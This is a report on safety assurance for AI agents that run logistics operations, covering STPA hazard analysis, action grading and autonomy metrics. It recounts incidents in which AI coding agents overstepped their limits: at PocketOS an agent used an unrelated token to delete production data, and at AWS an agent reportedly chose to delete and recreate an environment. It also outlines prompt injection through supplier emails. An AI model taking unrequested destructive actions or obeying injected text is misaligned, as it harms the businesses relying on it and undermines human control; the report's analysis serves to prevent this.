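# Safety assurance for AI agents that act across fleet, warehouse and supplier systems without human review

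## What an orchestration agent does in a logistics network

A logistics network moves goods from suppliers to customers through hubs: warehouses, sorting centres, and cross-docks where freight passes from one truck to another with little or no storage in between. Companies usually run these networks with separate programs for trucks, buildings and purchasing, and people have traditionally carried information between them. An orchestration agent is an AI system that plans across several of these systems and issues the commands that carry out the plan. An action is a command that changes the state of one of these systems, such as a reroute, a dock change or a purchase order, so looking up a stock level does not count as one.

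An orchestration agent is often more than one program. In *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*, Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar (2026) describe a design in which many narrow agents, each typically built around a large language model, work under one coordinating layer. All three work for a vendor, Skan AI, and their paper is more a proposal than a test of the design. Since the coordinating layer governs what the narrow agents do, it makes sense to assess the safety of the whole assembly as one orchestration agent.

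### The three kinds of system it writes to

On the fleet side, the agent writes to a transport management system, which records each load, the truck or carrier assigned to it, its route and its appointments. Telematics units on the trucks report position, speed and often cargo temperature. The agent uses this data to change the transport plan, and the driver sees the new route on a screen and follows it. C.H. Robinson (2025), a large American freight broker, built its agents on its own transport management system, where they track shipments, process documents and audit invoices.

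Inside a hub, the warehouse management system records where every pallet is, what workers should pick next, and each truck's dock and time slot. Control software below it runs the conveyors, the robots, and the sorters that read labels and push each parcel towards its outbound lane. Some commands reach a machine without going through a person. In Forsal.pl's *Firmy chcą AI w magazynach, ale czas i pieniądze decydują o wszystkim*, Mikołaj Garbarek of the software vendor PSI Polska describes AI joined to a warehouse management system as a control centre for robots, sorters and conveyors. MHL News' *Half of New Warehouses Will Be Human-Optional by 2030* reports that the research firm Gartner expects most companies to need more than one type of robot, and therefore another platform to coordinate them. An orchestration agent moves goods by sending instructions to other systems.

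To order from suppliers, the agent writes to an ordering system, which is usually part of the enterprise resource planning (ERP) software that also keeps the accounts. It also writes to supplier portals, the websites or data links through which a supplier confirms a quantity and a date. Unlike a dock change, a purchase order is acted on by another company, and within an hour the supplier may have set stock aside and booked a truck.

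No single product covers fleet, warehouse and supplier systems. Companies piece orchestration together from separate planning, visibility and analytics tools, and the data they get from trading partners is often incomplete or unreliable, according to a Gartner survey summarised in MHL News' *AI Not Driving Supply Chain Operations Redesign*. Gartner advises adding a layer of agents over the old systems instead of replacing them. In MHL News' *Technology Integration Blocking Scaling Supply Chain AI*, 56% of supply chain chiefs call integration with those systems a major challenge. The World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous orchestration is the next frontier in supply chain management* lists inputs ranging from inventory levels and tracking data to emails, meeting notes and market news. An agent can therefore combine data of very different ages, such as a truck position from ten seconds ago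 and a supplier's email from last week.

### One decision, from data to confirmation

Suppose a truck due at a hub at 9:00 is running ninety minutes late. In the design of Adimulam and colleagues, whose own running example is loan underwriting, the decision would go roughly like this:

1. The telematics feed shows the truck's position. The agent works out an arrival time of 10:30, compares it with the appointment, and finds that another truck has the dock at 10:30.
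2. A planning unit breaks the goal (unload both trucks today) into tasks: find a free dock, move one appointment, tell the driver and the dock crew.
3. A policy unit supplies the rules for those tasks, for instance that refrigerated loads may not wait in the yard.
4. An execution unit sends the commands. Each is a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its values: move this appointment to dock 6 at 10:30. Many agents make such calls through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface that checks the form of the request and the agent's access rights and keeps a log.
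5. The warehouse management system accepts or rejects the request, and a state unit records the answer. A quality component later compares the outcome with what the plan called for.

In the last step, "confirmation" means only that the warehouse management system has changed its record. The first pallet scan shows whether the truck actually unloaded at dock 6. Until then, the agent keeps planning from the record.

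C.H. Robinson runs a loop of this kind for missed pickups in less-than-truckload freight, where one truck collects goods from up to 20 shippers. Before it used agents, staff who could not establish a shipment's status offered the load to carriers again, and a second truck often arrived to find the freight already gone or still not ready. Now, when a shipment lacks a pickup confirmation, an agent telephones the carrier to ask what happened. In the workflow shown in slides by C.H. Robinson (2026), if the carrier gives a pickup time, such as 12:03, it goes into the tracking system. If the goods were not ready, the case passes to a reasoning step that determines what to do next, and people handle exceptions. C.H. Robinson says that it has automated 95% of these checks, saving over 350 hours of manual work a day, and that unnecessary return trips have fallen by 42%. These are the company's own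 figures, and the 95% covers finding out what happened, not the decisions that follow.

### Advice to a planner and direct execution

Up to the fourth step, an agent that advises and an agent that acts can be the same software. The advisory version then shows a planner the new dock plan and waits, while the executing version sends the plan. In C.H. Robinson (2026), the press release for the company's latest system, strategy chief Arun Rajan presents execution as the whole point, saying that supply chains suffer from "the gap between knowing and doing". Matt Elenjickal, chief executive of the tracking company FourKites, makes the same case in Logistics Viewpoints' *The AI-Powered Operating Layer Has Arrived*. In his example, which is close to the one above, the agent detects a late inbound shipment, recalculates the dock schedule and notifies the hub before anyone there has opened a spreadsheet.

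With a human in the loop, a person decides before the agent acts, while with a human on the loop, the agent acts on its own and a person watches and can intervene. A company can use both in one workflow, for example by letting the agent make dock changes but requiring a person to approve anything that costs money.

Vendors use the terms loosely, so it helps to look at the order of events. One of the C.H. Robinson slides shows an agent that emails price quotes to customers within 32 seconds. The step labelled "Human in the Loop" comes after the customer has the price, when the account team gives feedback to refine later quotes. On the definitions above, this is at best a human on the loop.

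### How far deployment has gone in 2026

C.H. Robinson says its technology is "autonomously handling 92% of 4PL shipments globally", from creating the order through routing, delivery, exceptions and paying the carrier. In fourth-party logistics (4PL), a company manages a customer's whole logistics operation, including the carriers who do the driving. In FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step*, Jordan Kass, who heads the Managed Solutions division, ties the 92% to that division's 4PL customers. C.H. Robinson as a whole manages about 37 million shipments a year, but the company's announcement doesn't give the number that are 4PL. It also doesn't define "autonomously", so it is unclear whether the 92% includes shipments where an employee stepped in to settle a question.

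Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* repeats the 92% figure without an independent check, and also cites Gartner analyst Thomas O'Connor's view that AI is at the "peak of inflated expectations". Some scepticism is fair, but the system's design suggests that it carries out decisions and also changes how it makes later ones. One program, the Lean AI Planner, runs the shipments through hundreds of agents (the company spoke of dozens in August 2025). A second, the Lean AI Engineer, analyses the results and adapts the logic of later decisions. Kass advertises that the combination will repair itself "without an alert or a human noticing a problem first". The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026) reported that the company also introduced agents for global freight in October 2026.

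For warehouses there is a broader source. The Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Mecalux, a warehouse technology company, surveyed nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries. Peachey (2026), in *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028*, reported the headline result on 18 November 2026. According to MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies*, 56% of organisations said they had agentic AI in large-scale deployment or full integration, though about three in four applications had been at their current stage for less than a year. Respondents also described what their agents may do without approval:

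| Decision the agent takes without human approval | Share of agentic use cases |
|---|---|
| Inventory movements | 51% |
| Data corrections | 42% |
| Customer-facing commitments | 22% |
| Financial decisions | 12% |

The most common form of oversight was a human on the loop.

Other surveys found much lower adoption. MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* reports a Capgemini survey of 1,000 senior executives in which 22% of organisations had piloted or implemented agents in their supply chains, up from 16% in 2025. In inFlow Inventory's poll of 400 operations professionals, *81% of Inventory Operators Want AI. Only 11% Are Using It* (2026), 11% used any AI tool in their daily work and 85% used spreadsheets as a primary inventory tool. The spread from 56% to 11% is too wide to be sampling error, so the surveys must have reached different kinds of company or counted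 different things as AI in use. Mecalux and inFlow also both sell software to the people they describe. The table's pattern, that companies let agents move stock well before they let them spend money, is probably more reliable than any of the adoption figures. In a Gartner survey of 213 procurement executives, covered in IT-Online's *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (2026), only 18% had fully defined when AI may operate alone and when a person must approve.

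Forecasts of how much AI will decide on its own vary with what they measure. In the MIT and Mecalux survey, 57% of companies thought that by 2028 AI would independently make or carry out more than a quarter of their day-to-day warehouse decisions. Gartner predicts that by 2030 only 5% of organisations that automate supply chain planning will make at least a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously, according to IT-Online's *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (2026). The World Economic Forum cites another Gartner projection, that half of all supply chain management software will use agents to execute decisions by the same year. All three forecasts could come true, because moving a pallet is a far more routine decision than setting an inventory policy, and buyers can leave a software function switched off. In the Capgemini figures, the share of executives who expect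 fully automated supply chains within three to five years fell from 37% to 25% in a year.

### An invented distributor

A hypothetical distributor has 400 trucks, 6 hubs and 120 suppliers. Its orchestration agent takes 20,000 actions a day, about fourteen a minute, and no one approves them individually. Most are routine, such as moving a delivery by ten minutes or correcting a carton count.

If the sorter at Hub A fails at 14:00, an orchestration agent might send 60 trucks to Hub B, rearrange Hub B's dock slots to receive them, and order 8,000 replacement units from a second supplier. Such disruptions are fairly common. In a poll of 114 American supply chain executives for *Warehouses Lack Agility and Pay The Price* (2026), a report by the vendor Lucas Systems, 85% reported up to ten significant unplanned disruptions in the past year and 7% reported more than ten.

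The sixty reroutes and the purchase order make up only about 0.3% of the day's actions, but they redirect 15% of the fleet and commit the company to a large purchase. The number of actions is therefore a poor measure of what is at stake. The plan also affects fleet, warehouse and supplier systems at once, and the purchase order makes this agent one of the minority that may make financial decisions alone. If the agent had only advised, a planner would have seen three proposals and might have called Hub A to ask how long the repair would take. Because the agent acts on its own, the trucks are rerouted before anyone makes that call.

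Judging such a plan takes a few more terms. A hazard is a state of the operation that can lead to injury, loss or serious disruption. Sixty trucks on their way to Hub B are not yet a hazard, but a yard at Hub B with more trucks than it can hold, and a queue out onto the public road, is one. A guardrail is an automatic constraint that blocks or reduces an action, whatever the agent's reasoning. A ceiling on the size of a single purchase order would be a guardrail, and it could stop the order for 8,000 units however good the agent's case for it. (Adimulam and colleagues use the word more broadly, for measures that keep agents from producing false or conflicting outputs.)

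A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The distributor's safety case would have to cover this agent in these six hubs, with the authority it actually has, including the authority to spend. Evidence from an agent that only advises would not transfer directly, because the planner caught some of that agent's mistakes. A figure like C.H. Robinson's 92% would not help much either, since it measures how much work a system does, not how often the work goes wrong.

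## How an unreviewed action causes harm

An action can do harm even when the agent has permission to send it and the receiving system carries it out correctly, so looking for broken parts is not enough. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles, looks instead at commands and at the circumstances in which they become dangerous. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

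1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who or what commands what, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. Work out how the controller could come to give that command, or how a good command could go astray.

For the distributor, the losses include injuries, damaged goods, wasted money and customers left without stock. Its hazards include an overfull yard, a driver on the road who should be resting, incompatible chemicals side by side, a person in the path of a warehouse robot, and orders for more stock than the company can use. Leveson and Thomas advise stating each hazard as a condition of the whole system and keeping the list to about seven to ten. The broken sorter at Hub A is a possible cause of a hazard, so it would not be on the list.

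A controller is anything that gives commands, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts people, teams, computer programs and AI agents as controllers. The distributor's diagram would therefore show both the orchestration agent and the night dispatcher, who can send the same truck somewhere else.

### Four kinds of unsafe command

A controller can fail to give a command that the situation needs. It can give a harmful one, including one that is too large, too small or in the wrong direction. It can give a sound command too early, too late or out of order, and it can stop a lasting command too soon or keep it in force too long. Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete. On the afternoon when the sorter at Hub A fails, they might produce the following:

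| Kind of unsafe command | Fleet | Hub | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed action not given | The agent arranges no rest or relief for drivers who have queued for hours at Hub B. They drive on tired, and one crashes. | It does not stop the robots in an aisle where staff are moving pallets by hand. A robot hits someone. | It does not reorder goods stuck at Hub A. Customers run out, and the distributor pays penalties. |
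| Harmful action given | It sends 60 trucks to Hub B, whose yard has room for 40. The queue reaches the public road, and a car runs into it. | It puts pool chlorine in the only free bay, next to drums of solvent. A leak starts a fire. | It orders 8,000 units that are already on trucks heading for Hub B. The distributor pays for stock it does not need. |
| Wrong time or order | The reroute reaches a driver after the turn-off for Hub B and adds two hours to a shift that was nearly over. | It restarts the robots before the staff have left the aisle. | It places the order just after the supplier's daily cut-off. The goods come a day late, by express freight. |
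| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It keeps diverting trucks after the sorter is running again. Drivers make long detours for nothing. | It lifts the robots' temporary speed limit while extra staff are still on the floor. | It leaves a daily repeat order in force after Hub A reopens, and 8,000 more units arrive every morning. |

The harms in the supplier column are financial, while those in the hub column are all injuries and fires. Moving a pallet of chlorine costs almost nothing, so a rule based only on an action's price would allow it. Inventory movements were also the decision that companies in the MIT and Mecalux survey most often left to agents without approval.

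None of these commands is always unsafe. On most days the distributor wants the agent to send a truck to Hub B, so each entry has to give the circumstances that make the command unsafe. "The agent sends a truck to Hub B while the yard is full" is usable because an engineer can write a check for a full yard, whereas "The agent sends a truck to Hub B and causes a crash" gives only the result. Leveson and Thomas also keep the controller's beliefs out of the entry. The agent's belief that the yard had room is a cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

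The last row applies only to commands that stay in force until something ends them, such as a repeat order or a diversion. It doesn't apply to a single purchase order, which is over once the agent has sent it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies wrong timing and wrong duration as particularly hard to handle, because AI can act so much faster than the people supervising it. The agent could send all sixty reroutes before the dispatcher had finished reading the first. Similar speed also mattered in the 2012 loss at the trading firm Knight Capital, whose software kept sending unintended orders.

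STPA is a worst-case method, so a ceiling on order size would not remove the 8,000 units from the table. The ceiling might fail or be set too high. The drawback is that the table doesn't show how often an unsafe action would happen. An agent that takes 20,000 actions a day might restart the robots too early once a week or once in ten years, and the distributor would need other evidence to tell which.

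### Where the unsafe command comes from

A controller acts on its picture of the world, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. The picture can be wrong because a report is false, a true report comes late, the controller misreads it, or no feed supplies the fact that matters. At 14:00 the agent may have live truck positions but a yard count for Hub B from 13:20. If it treats the count as current, it will send trucks to spaces that have since filled. Sources can also conflict, as when the warehouse system lists dock 6 as free but the dock supervisor has reported it blocked.

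A system can also misinterpret accurate data. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft has just landed and its anti-skid system briefly brings the measured wheel speed to zero. The brake controller treats this as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, and does not brake. Similarly, Hub A's sorter could report zero parcels a minute while a crew clears a jam. The agent could mistake the five-minute pause for a breakdown and move sixty trucks.

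Leveson and Thomas describe another common flaw, assuming that an earlier command worked. The agent does this when it plans around a dock change that the warehouse system has accepted but no pallet scan has yet confirmed. A sound command can also fail after the agent sends it. A reroute has no effect if the driver's screen has no signal or the dispatcher's older instruction takes priority.

An agent with accurate data can still cause harm if it misreads its goal. A manager who asks it to unload every truck today also wants chlorine kept away from solvents and drivers home on time, but may not think to say so. Abdelwahab argues in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026) that a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent acts on an interpretation of its task that can drift. He works for Railway, a hosting company with a stake in one of the incidents below,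 but his point doesn't depend on that.

Sometimes the goal is clear, but the agent takes a step towards it that no one authorised. Suppose the warehouse system refuses to put the chlorine in the free bay because of its hazard class. The agent changes the class in the record, and the system accepts the booking. The company lets the agent correct records, but it had carton counts in mind, not hazard classes. An agent's permissions, meaning what the business systems will accept from its login, are often wider than its authority, meaning what the company intends it to do.

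Outsiders can also supply the instruction. An agent that reads supplier emails may treat text in one of them as a command, such as a line telling it to send all future orders to a new address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on GitHub, the code-hosting site, where planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. The paper also notes that a persistent attacker may need only one success, so a filter that catches most attempts gives limited protection. To cover attacks in STPA, analysts also ask at each point in the control structure whether an adversary could have caused the same fault. For example, a forged email about dock 6 gives the agent the same false information as an outdated one.

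The hardest cause to catch is a combination of actions that are each valid. Doshi and colleagues describe an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and notifies the user's colleagues, as it should, but also tells them the reason. It was allowed to read the calendar and send email, but it should not have put the medical details in the email. No attacker was involved. The sixty reroutes can fail similarly. Each passes a check that Hub B has a free space at 14:00, but no check counts the other fifty-nine. Orders from several agents can also amplify one another up a supply chain.

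Doshi and colleagues tested their approach on a formal model of such an agent, not on a running one. Without added rules, the analysis software quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data. They argue for narrow agents, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. Companies want an orchestration agent because it can act across fleet, hubs and suppliers, so it is fairly far from narrow.

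### The PocketOS deletion

Several of these causes came together in April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Railway hosted its data, and PocketOS used an AI coding tool called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. It went like this:

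1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that programmers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
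4. It sent a single deletion request to Railway's programming interface (API). Railway accepted the token and asked for no confirmation. The volume held the live production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they went too. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

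The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though published dates differ. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he said a Railway announcement, which was made on 23 April, came the day before the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday in 2026.

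The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also misstates the length of the outage as 30 hours. That was how long Crane had waited without learning whether Railway could recover the data, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. The full data came back on Sunday, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message with Monday's date, probably because of a time difference. The rental firms therefore spent about two days without complete records.

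Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the customer's backups "look unavailable" on screen. If so, much of the weekend's harm came from PocketOS not knowing that a usable copy existed.

#### The agent's error and the design around it

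The agent itself erred by choosing a destructive step that no one had requested, using a credential from outside its task, and not checking what the volume contained. When Crane asked why, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That reply is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a language model can write a convincing explanation whether or not it is true.

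Crane treats the agent's reply as a confession that it broke every rule it had. The agent did break one rule it quoted, which seems to have been a project rule against guessing. But another rule it quoted banned destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's version history, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover the call to Railway's API, which is not a git command.

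The error did so much damage because of how access and backups were designed. Another Railway customer had already lost production data through the same API call on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how the customer tried to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleted the wrong one. It doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

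Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit what a token could access. Crane says that they could not, and that every token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab says that customers could create tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the setup process did not make this obvious. Most of the levels he lists limit where a token works, not what it can do, so even a narrower token for managing live web domains might have been able to delete live data. PocketOS was also partly responsible. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes Crane conceding, to a critic who said that he blamed everyone but his own company, that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer".

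Fixing any one of several faults would probably have prevented or limited the loss. If the agent had not acted on its own initiative, the token would have stayed unused in its file. If the token had carried fewer permissions, the request would have failed, and if deletion had been delayed, someone could have cancelled it. Railway has since added a delay, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that customers could undo API deletions for 48 hours.

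### The disputed outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported a similar failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

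Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem. It had also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

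The newspaper reported a second incident, involving an older tool called Amazon Q Developer. In its blog post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was denying only that it had affected AWS.

Both sides accept that Cost Explorer went down, that an AI tool was involved and that its user had too much access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* finds Amazon's explanation hard to reconcile with the safeguards it added afterwards, which included mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Those safeguards are weak evidence against Amazon's explanation, since a company would tighten access after a permissions error too. A better objection is that Amazon's blog post does not address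 the reported decision to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, as the Railway customer did on 13 April, but this does not show that an engineer would have chosen to delete a working environment. Amazon also gave no figures to support its statement that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools.

STPA allows an investigator to attribute an incident to both user error and AI error. If the Financial Times' sources are right, deleting the environment was an unsafe command, and the system accepted it because of the broad permissions. An investigator would record both the command and the permissions, because peer review can stop a bad command before it reaches production but does not make an agent less likely to propose one.

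## Which actions may run without a person

There would be little point in having the distributor's agent if a person had to approve every action, but without any approvals the order for 8,000 units would go through. The distributor therefore needs authority limits, which are rules that set which actions the agent may take alone and up to what size or total. It has to grade the actions before it can set these limits.

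### Grading an action

Whether an action may run without a person depends mostly on whether anyone can undo it, how much it could cost, how soon someone would notice a mistake, how many people or firms it affects, and how familiar the situation is.

Reversibility is the most developed of these. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions that change something into four classes. An action is restorable if the agent can put everything back as it was. It is compensable if another action can offset it at a known, limited cost, as when a buyer cancels an order and pays a fee. It is hard to recover if fixing it takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort, and otherwise it is irreversible. By default, the agent takes restorable actions and then tells someone. It asks before a compensable action unless the cost fits a pre-approved budget. It asks every time before an action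 that is hard to recover, and it never takes an irreversible action alone.

An action is restorable only if the old state is on record in full, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A purchase order stops being restorable once the supplier sets stock aside, so an action can lose this classification within the hour. Restoring the old state can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone had edited since, they erased the later edits in all eight runs. Resetting Hub B's dock plan to its 14:00 version would also erase any changes the dock supervisor had made by 14:30.

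Applying written definitions still takes judgement. Sufi rated 148 software tools and agreed with the pair's own draft list on only 75. Where he differed, he usually chose a stricter class. He was mostly approving ratings that an AI had suggested, so the figure doesn't measure how accurate the list is. But the disagreement suggests that the distributor should have two people grade each action and use the stricter grade.

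The other questions cover risks that reversibility misses. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions partly by whether they affect only the user's own objects or also another party. This distinguishes an internal stock transfer from a purchase order, which involves a supplier. Another question, from the software security paper *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), is whether there is a check independent of the agent, since such a check can expose a mistake early. The familiarity of the situation also matters, because an agent's good record on ordinary days is weak evidence of how it will perform when a hub closes.

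Six of the distributor's actions might be graded like this:

| Action | Undoing it | Possible loss | Mistake noticed | Who is affected | Familiarity | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two dock slots | Easy until a truck docks | A short wait | Within minutes | Two drivers and a dock crew | Many times a day | Agent |
| Reroute one truck | Possible, with extra driving | A late delivery, a tired driver | Within the hour | One driver, a few customers | Many times a day | Agent, if the driver has enough hours left |
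| Move pool chlorine to another bay | Easy until something leaks | Fire and injuries | Perhaps only at the leak | Everyone in the hub | Weekly | Agent, but only to bays on a fixed list |
| Reroute 60 trucks to Hub B | Partly, since they are on the road | A blocked road, missed deliveries | When the yard fills | 60 drivers, many customers, other road users | A few times a year | Person |
| Order 8,000 units from a second supplier | At a fee, once the supplier has acted | The cost of unwanted stock | Days later | The supplier and its carrier | Rare at this size | Person |
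| Appoint a sole supplier | Hard, because the others find new customers | Months of shortages | After months | All competing suppliers, many customers | Rare, and different each time | Person, using the agent's comparison |

Each row's worst answer should count for more than its average. If the agent went by the average, it could put chlorine anywhere, because most of the answers in the chlorine row look harmless.

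The fourth row repeats the action in the second row sixty times, so a limit on single reroutes would not catch it. The distributor needs a limit on the total, say ten trucks to any one hub in half an hour. This limit also helps when time is short. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that if a decision can't wait for a competent review, a company can either let the machine act within bounds that a person set beforehand or not automate the decision. Here, the agent could divert the first ten trucks immediately while the dispatcher decides about the other fifty.

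#### Formulas and confidence scores

A formula can combine some of these grades, but the details matter. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes one for automatic repairs to computer systems:

$$RC = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\max}}(1 - r)$$

Here *r* is the action's reversibility (from 0 to 1), *B* is the extent of its effects, and *B*<sub>max</sub> is the largest extent among the options being considered. If the result is at least 0.6, the repair runs without a person. The paper gives shifting network traffic an *r* of 0.30, based on 30 past recoveries labelled by hand.

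Suppose that rerouting trucks has the same *r*. If sending 60 trucks to Hub B is the most far-reaching option, it scores 0.30 and goes to a person. If the agent also considers redirecting all 400 trucks, the 60-truck plan scores 1 − 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.895 and runs, even though it is no safer than before. Its score rises only because the agent considered a more far-reaching option. A fixed maximum would avoid this.

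An agent's confidence isn't enough to decide whether it may act without a person, because a confidence score doesn't include the size of the loss. Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, a wrong dock swap costs €50, and a wrong bulk order costs €200,000. At 99% confidence, the expected loss is €0.50 for the swap and €2,000 for the order. If all 20,000 daily actions had that score, about 200 would be wrong every day.

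The score may not be accurate either, though low confidence is still a good reason for the agent to stop and ask. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that developers should calibrate a score, meaning check it against how often the system is right, before showing it to anyone. A reviewer also needs to know which event the percentage describes and whether the current case resembles the ones the percentage is based on. An agent working from an old yard count could be very confident that Hub B has room even if it is full.

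### Authority and autonomy

Authority is what an agent is permitted to decide, while autonomy is how independently it acts in practice. If the distributor lets the agent place orders of up to €50,000 but the agent asks a buyer about nearly every one, it has a lot of authority but little autonomy. The opposite is true of an agent that may only change dock slots but never asks anyone about them. Grading an action helps to settle the agent's authority. Its autonomy has to be measured while it works, because changing the model or its instructions can change how independently the agent acts.

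Authority can also cover only part of an action. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent report on evaluating business agents, uses "standing" to mean authority to start, approve or complete an action at a particular time. In one of its examples, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment but may not send it without the required approval. Similarly, the distributor's agent could prepare the 8,000-unit order but wait for approval before placing it.

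#### How the autonomy score works

In July 2026, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, proposed a way to measure autonomy from a log of an agent's tasks. Their framework has three dimensions:

- In delegation, someone hands the agent a task and expects it to finish the task on its own.
- In consultation, the agent asks for information, advice or approval before it continues.
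- In collaboration, the agent and someone else plan or carry out a task together.

Only delegation and consultation enter the score. The initiative rate (IR) is the share of tasks that the agent generated itself instead of receiving from outside. The consultation rate (CR) is the share of tasks on which it consulted someone. The autonomy score (AS) combines them, with two weights that add up to 1:

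$$AS = w_1 \times IR + w_2 \times (1 - CR)$$

Suppose the sorter failure produces 20 tasks, and the agent generated 18 of them and consulted someone on 12. The initiative rate is 0.9 and the consultation rate is 0.6. With equal weights, the score is 0.65. Giving consultation four-fifths of the weight lowers the score to 0.50, while giving initiative four-fifths raises it to 0.80. A score therefore can't be interpreted without its weights, and Trumpler and colleagues don't give the ones they used in their experiment.

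The score has two other problems. An agent that starts with three tasks and adds three of its own has an initiative rate of 0.5, but if it splits the work it added into 27 smaller tasks, the rate rises to 0.9 even though the agent is no more independent. The score also gives a dock swap the same weight as appointing a sole supplier. The distributor could still use the score to notice that an agent has stopped asking questions, provided it calculates the score separately for each kind of action.

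#### The beer-game experiment

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer game, a simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor (not this report's invented company) and a factory each order from the next company up the chain. A language model played each tier for ten weeks. An order took two weeks to reach the supplier, and the goods took at least two more to arrive. Each unit in stock cost €1, and each unit owed to a customer cost €2.

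The researchers varied the prompt for one tier at a time across five levels, from "the user decides everything" to "the user only watches", and kept the other tiers at the middle level. They ran each combination twelve times, for a total of 240 runs. When an agent consulted the user, a simple program answered in the user's place and always approved.

| Tier | Average cost | Estimated change in cost as the score goes from 0 to 1 | p-value |
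|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 |

The authors conclude that upstream tiers, those nearer the factory, gained from autonomy and that downstream tiers, those nearer the customer, lost. A regression that pooled all the runs supports a trend in that direction (p = 0.015), meaning that a slope at least this steep would appear 1.5% of the time if autonomy and cost were unrelated.

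I would not base an authority limit on this result. Tested individually, only the distributor and retailer slopes are significant at the usual 0.05 level, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for testing four tiers. The autonomy scores ran from 0.33 to 0.97 and averaged 0.83, so there is little evidence about agents with low autonomy. The agents also played badly, as they were told to reach a service level of at least 95%, but the retailer filled only 29% of demand on average.

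The paper suggests that downstream companies may benefit from closer human oversight because they face customer demand directly. The experiment can't show this, because its user approved everything and so never corrected an order. The prompt differed between runs and may have changed how the agents ordered as well as how often they asked for approval.

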